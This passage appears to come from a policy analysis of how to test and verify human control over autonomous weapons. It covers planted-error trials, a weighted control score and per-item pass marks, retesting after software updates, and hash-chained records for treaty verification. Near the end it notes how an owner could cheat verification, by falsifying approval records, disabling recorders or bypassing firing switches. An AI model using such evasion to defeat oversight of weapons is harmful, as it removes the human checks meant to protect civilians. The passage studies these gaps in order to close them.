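Fifty planted errors are too few for a precise result. If operators catch 30 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 73%, even if all operators are equally good. In practice, operators differ, so the number of operators matters too. Suppose testers plant 500 errors and individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If five operators share the errors, the margin of error is about 25 points either way, because one unusually careless person can greatly shift the average. With 50 operators, it falls to about seven points.

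The error rate in the trial should be close to the rate in service, because operators would soon become suspicious if testers saved time by making every third nomination wrong. At 5%, a trial with 500 errors needs 10,000 nominations. If each takes 20 seconds to review, that is about 67 minutes of work for each of 50 operators, which is feasible. At 0.5%, each operator needs about 11 hours. That is a long trial, but it would at least show how people perform when they are tired and mistakes are rare.

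For a supervised weapon, testers plant wrong engagements and count a stop as successful only if it takes effect before the weapon would have fired. A correct decision to stop that comes half a second late counts as a wrong attack. Testers should also leave long periods without planted errors, since a supervisor who expects an error every few minutes is more alert than one on an ordinary watch.

### Adding the results into one score

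A ministry with a dozen test results may want to combine them into one number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose such a number for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. Raters score five items from 0 to 1, and the total is a weighted sum:

> score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

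Understanding and prediction measure how well the state knows what the weapon will do. Override measures whether someone can abort the operation, time measures how long people have to intervene, and audit measures whether outsiders can review the records. The weights are illustrative.

A weapon that scores zero for time and perfectly on everything else still gets 0.90. A zero for time means that an action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can see it, so nobody can use the override before the harm happens. The override still adds 0.30 to the total if it is continuously available, as a perfect score requires.

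The pass mark depends on how likely the target is to be civilian. For a target with an 85% chance of being civilian, it is 0.875, which this weapon's total meets. Nayak and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide a weak score, and give their own example of a weak override offset by perfect scores elsewhere. They therefore also require each item to meet a minimum. The weapon fails here because its score for time is below the minimum of 0.85.

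However, the proposed treaty wording includes only the total. It would let a state avoid responsibility for harm by showing that the weapon's total had exceeded the pass mark and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed parameters. If a drafter copied the clause without adding the minimums, the weapon that leaves no time to intervene would meet the first condition.

The minimums are hard to justify. The paper sets the minimum score for time equal to the probability that the target is civilian, but nothing connects an 85% chance of hitting a civilian system with a score of 0.85 for time. An attacker who thinks a target is 85% likely to be civilian shouldn't attack it, however good the controls are.

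The scores also depend on who assigns them. Of the 12 cases in the paper, only an imaginary defensive system passed, with 0.91. Three instances of a language model rated the same system using the same criteria and gave it between 0.80 and 0.82. Nayak and colleagues report this difference and conclude that their method can identify weapons that lack human control more reliably than it can certify one that has it.

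A standard should instead set a pass mark for each item and express it as something a tester can count. These values are illustrative:

| Item | Pass mark, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Stop command | Fails less than 1% of the time in every permitted condition |
| Supervisor's response | Takes effect in time in at least 90% of wrong engagements |
| Wrong nominations | Operators refuse at least half |
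| Correct nominations | Operators refuse no more than 10% |
| Records | Investigators can reconstruct at least 95% of engagements |

A weapon that fails the test of the supervisor's response could not operate in supervised mode, even if its records were perfect. It might still qualify for a mode in which it waits for approval.

The requirement "with 95% confidence" makes the test stricter than it may appear. If supervisors stop 95 of 100 wrong engagements, the true rate could still be slightly below 90%, so that result narrowly misses the pass mark in the table.

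Separate pass marks make a sound weapon more likely to fail by chance as the number of tests grows. A weapon with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Larger trials reduce this problem, as do retests under rules set in advance. A weighted score can still help a buyer choose between two weapons that have both passed every test.

### When a good result stops applying

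A manufacturer will prefer to test its weapon with its best crew, in good weather, at a familiar site. Testers can counter this by choosing operators at random from the units that will use the weapon, and by testing at sites similar to those where it will be used. They can also limit a pass to specific tasks. The Department of Defense describes certifying autonomous systems one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications in stages. Under this approach, a gun could be certified for use on the open sea but not in a harbour.

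The limits matter because forces find new uses for their weapons. The department gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later developed ways to use against moving vehicles. A similar change in how an autonomous weapon is used could make earlier test results irrelevant, even if its software stayed the same.

Operators who know they are in a test may check nominations more carefully than usual. One remedy is to plant errors without announcing when. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An armed service could do something similar during routine simulator shifts, after telling operators in general terms that it may happen, and compare the results with those of announced tests. If operators caught 60% of errors in announced tests and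 35% in surprise ones, 35% would be the safer figure to use.

Software updates void results more often. The American directive requires tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse after a change, with automated tools where feasible. The operational test manual also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a weapon enters service. A standard could sort changes by their likely effect:

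- A correction to a spelling mistake on the display needs only the automated tests.
- A change to the permitted states needs a new model check and new fault trials.
- A retrained identification model needs new test images and another trial with operators.

Tests of a software update need to include operators because better software can change how people behave. Suppose an update reduces the number of wrong target nominations from 50 to 30 in 1,000. Before the update, operators caught 60% of the errors, which left 20 wrong attacks. If they come to trust the improved software and catch only 20%, there will be 24 wrong attacks. A test of the software alone would detect the drop in wrong nominations but not the rise in wrong attacks.

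Engineers can reduce retesting by using one of the simple checkpoint programs described earlier, as long as they leave it unchanged when they update the AI. The Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about the rest of a system that has a proven safeguard of this kind. That is reasonable for limits on area and time, but it doesn't justify less testing of target identification, because the program can't detect when the AI has misclassified a tractor as a tank.

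Some failures will be too rare to appear in any affordable trial. The department therefore expects testing to continue after a weapon enters service.

### Whether one state could verify another's compliance

All these tests require access to the weapon, its software and its crew. A foreign government usually has none of these. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that determines whether they wait for approval. Their owner could change that setting after the inspectors leave.

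The dummy-target test suggested earlier for the SGR-A1 would show only what one weapon did on one day. Reading the software would reveal much more, but few governments would give a rival the code of a weapon in service, because the rival could search it for ways to defeat the weapon.

Hardware is easier to verify. If a gun cannot fire until a person closes a switch in the firing circuit, inspectors can examine the switch and put a seal on the casing. The owner could bypass the switch during a war, but would find it hard to do so secretly in peacetime if inspectors kept returning. This might work for a small number of large, fixed weapons, but it is much less promising for thousands of cheap drones that soldiers can rewire in a workshop.

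Tamper-evident records could help after an incident. A computer can turn any record into a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if even one letter of the record changes. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, nobody can alter an old record without changing all the later hashes.

A state could send the latest hash of its records to a neutral body every hour. The hash would reveal nothing about operations if secret random data were mixed into each record. If a drone later hit a bus, the state could release the relevant records, and outsiders could check that they matched the hashes it had sent. The state would have at most an hour to alter a record before sending its hash abroad.

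Nayak and colleagues suggest a related role for the ICRC. They want states to deposit the findings of their weapons reviews with it within 90 days of a cyber weapon becoming ready for use. The ICRC might hesitate to hold evidence about particular attacks, since its work in war zones depends on all sides trusting it. Secrecy would also be a problem, because the details in weapon records that would settle a dispute may also reveal how the weapon works. Intelligence raises the same conflict. Nayak and colleagues would let governments submit it under seal, but they also want a rule against accusations based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test.

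Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the records since the state sent the hashes, but not that the records were true or complete. A weapon could record "approved by operator" when no operator was present, or be used in combat with its recorder switched off.

Designers can make this kind of cheating harder by building the weapon so that it cannot release a munition without first writing a numbered record. Inspectors could then compare the records with the stockpile. If 40 missiles were missing from the stockpile and the weapon held only 37 records, the owner would have to explain the other three. But the owner also builds the recorder, and could build other weapons without one.

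Verification is more realistic between a buyer and a seller, or between allies, than between rivals. A navy that buys a gun can run the trials itself, keep a hash of the software that passed, and check that every gun it receives has the same version. Rivals might use records to settle a dispute about one attack, if the state that carried it out agreed to release them, but they could not use such records to confirm that another country's whole fleet was waiting for human approval at a given moment.
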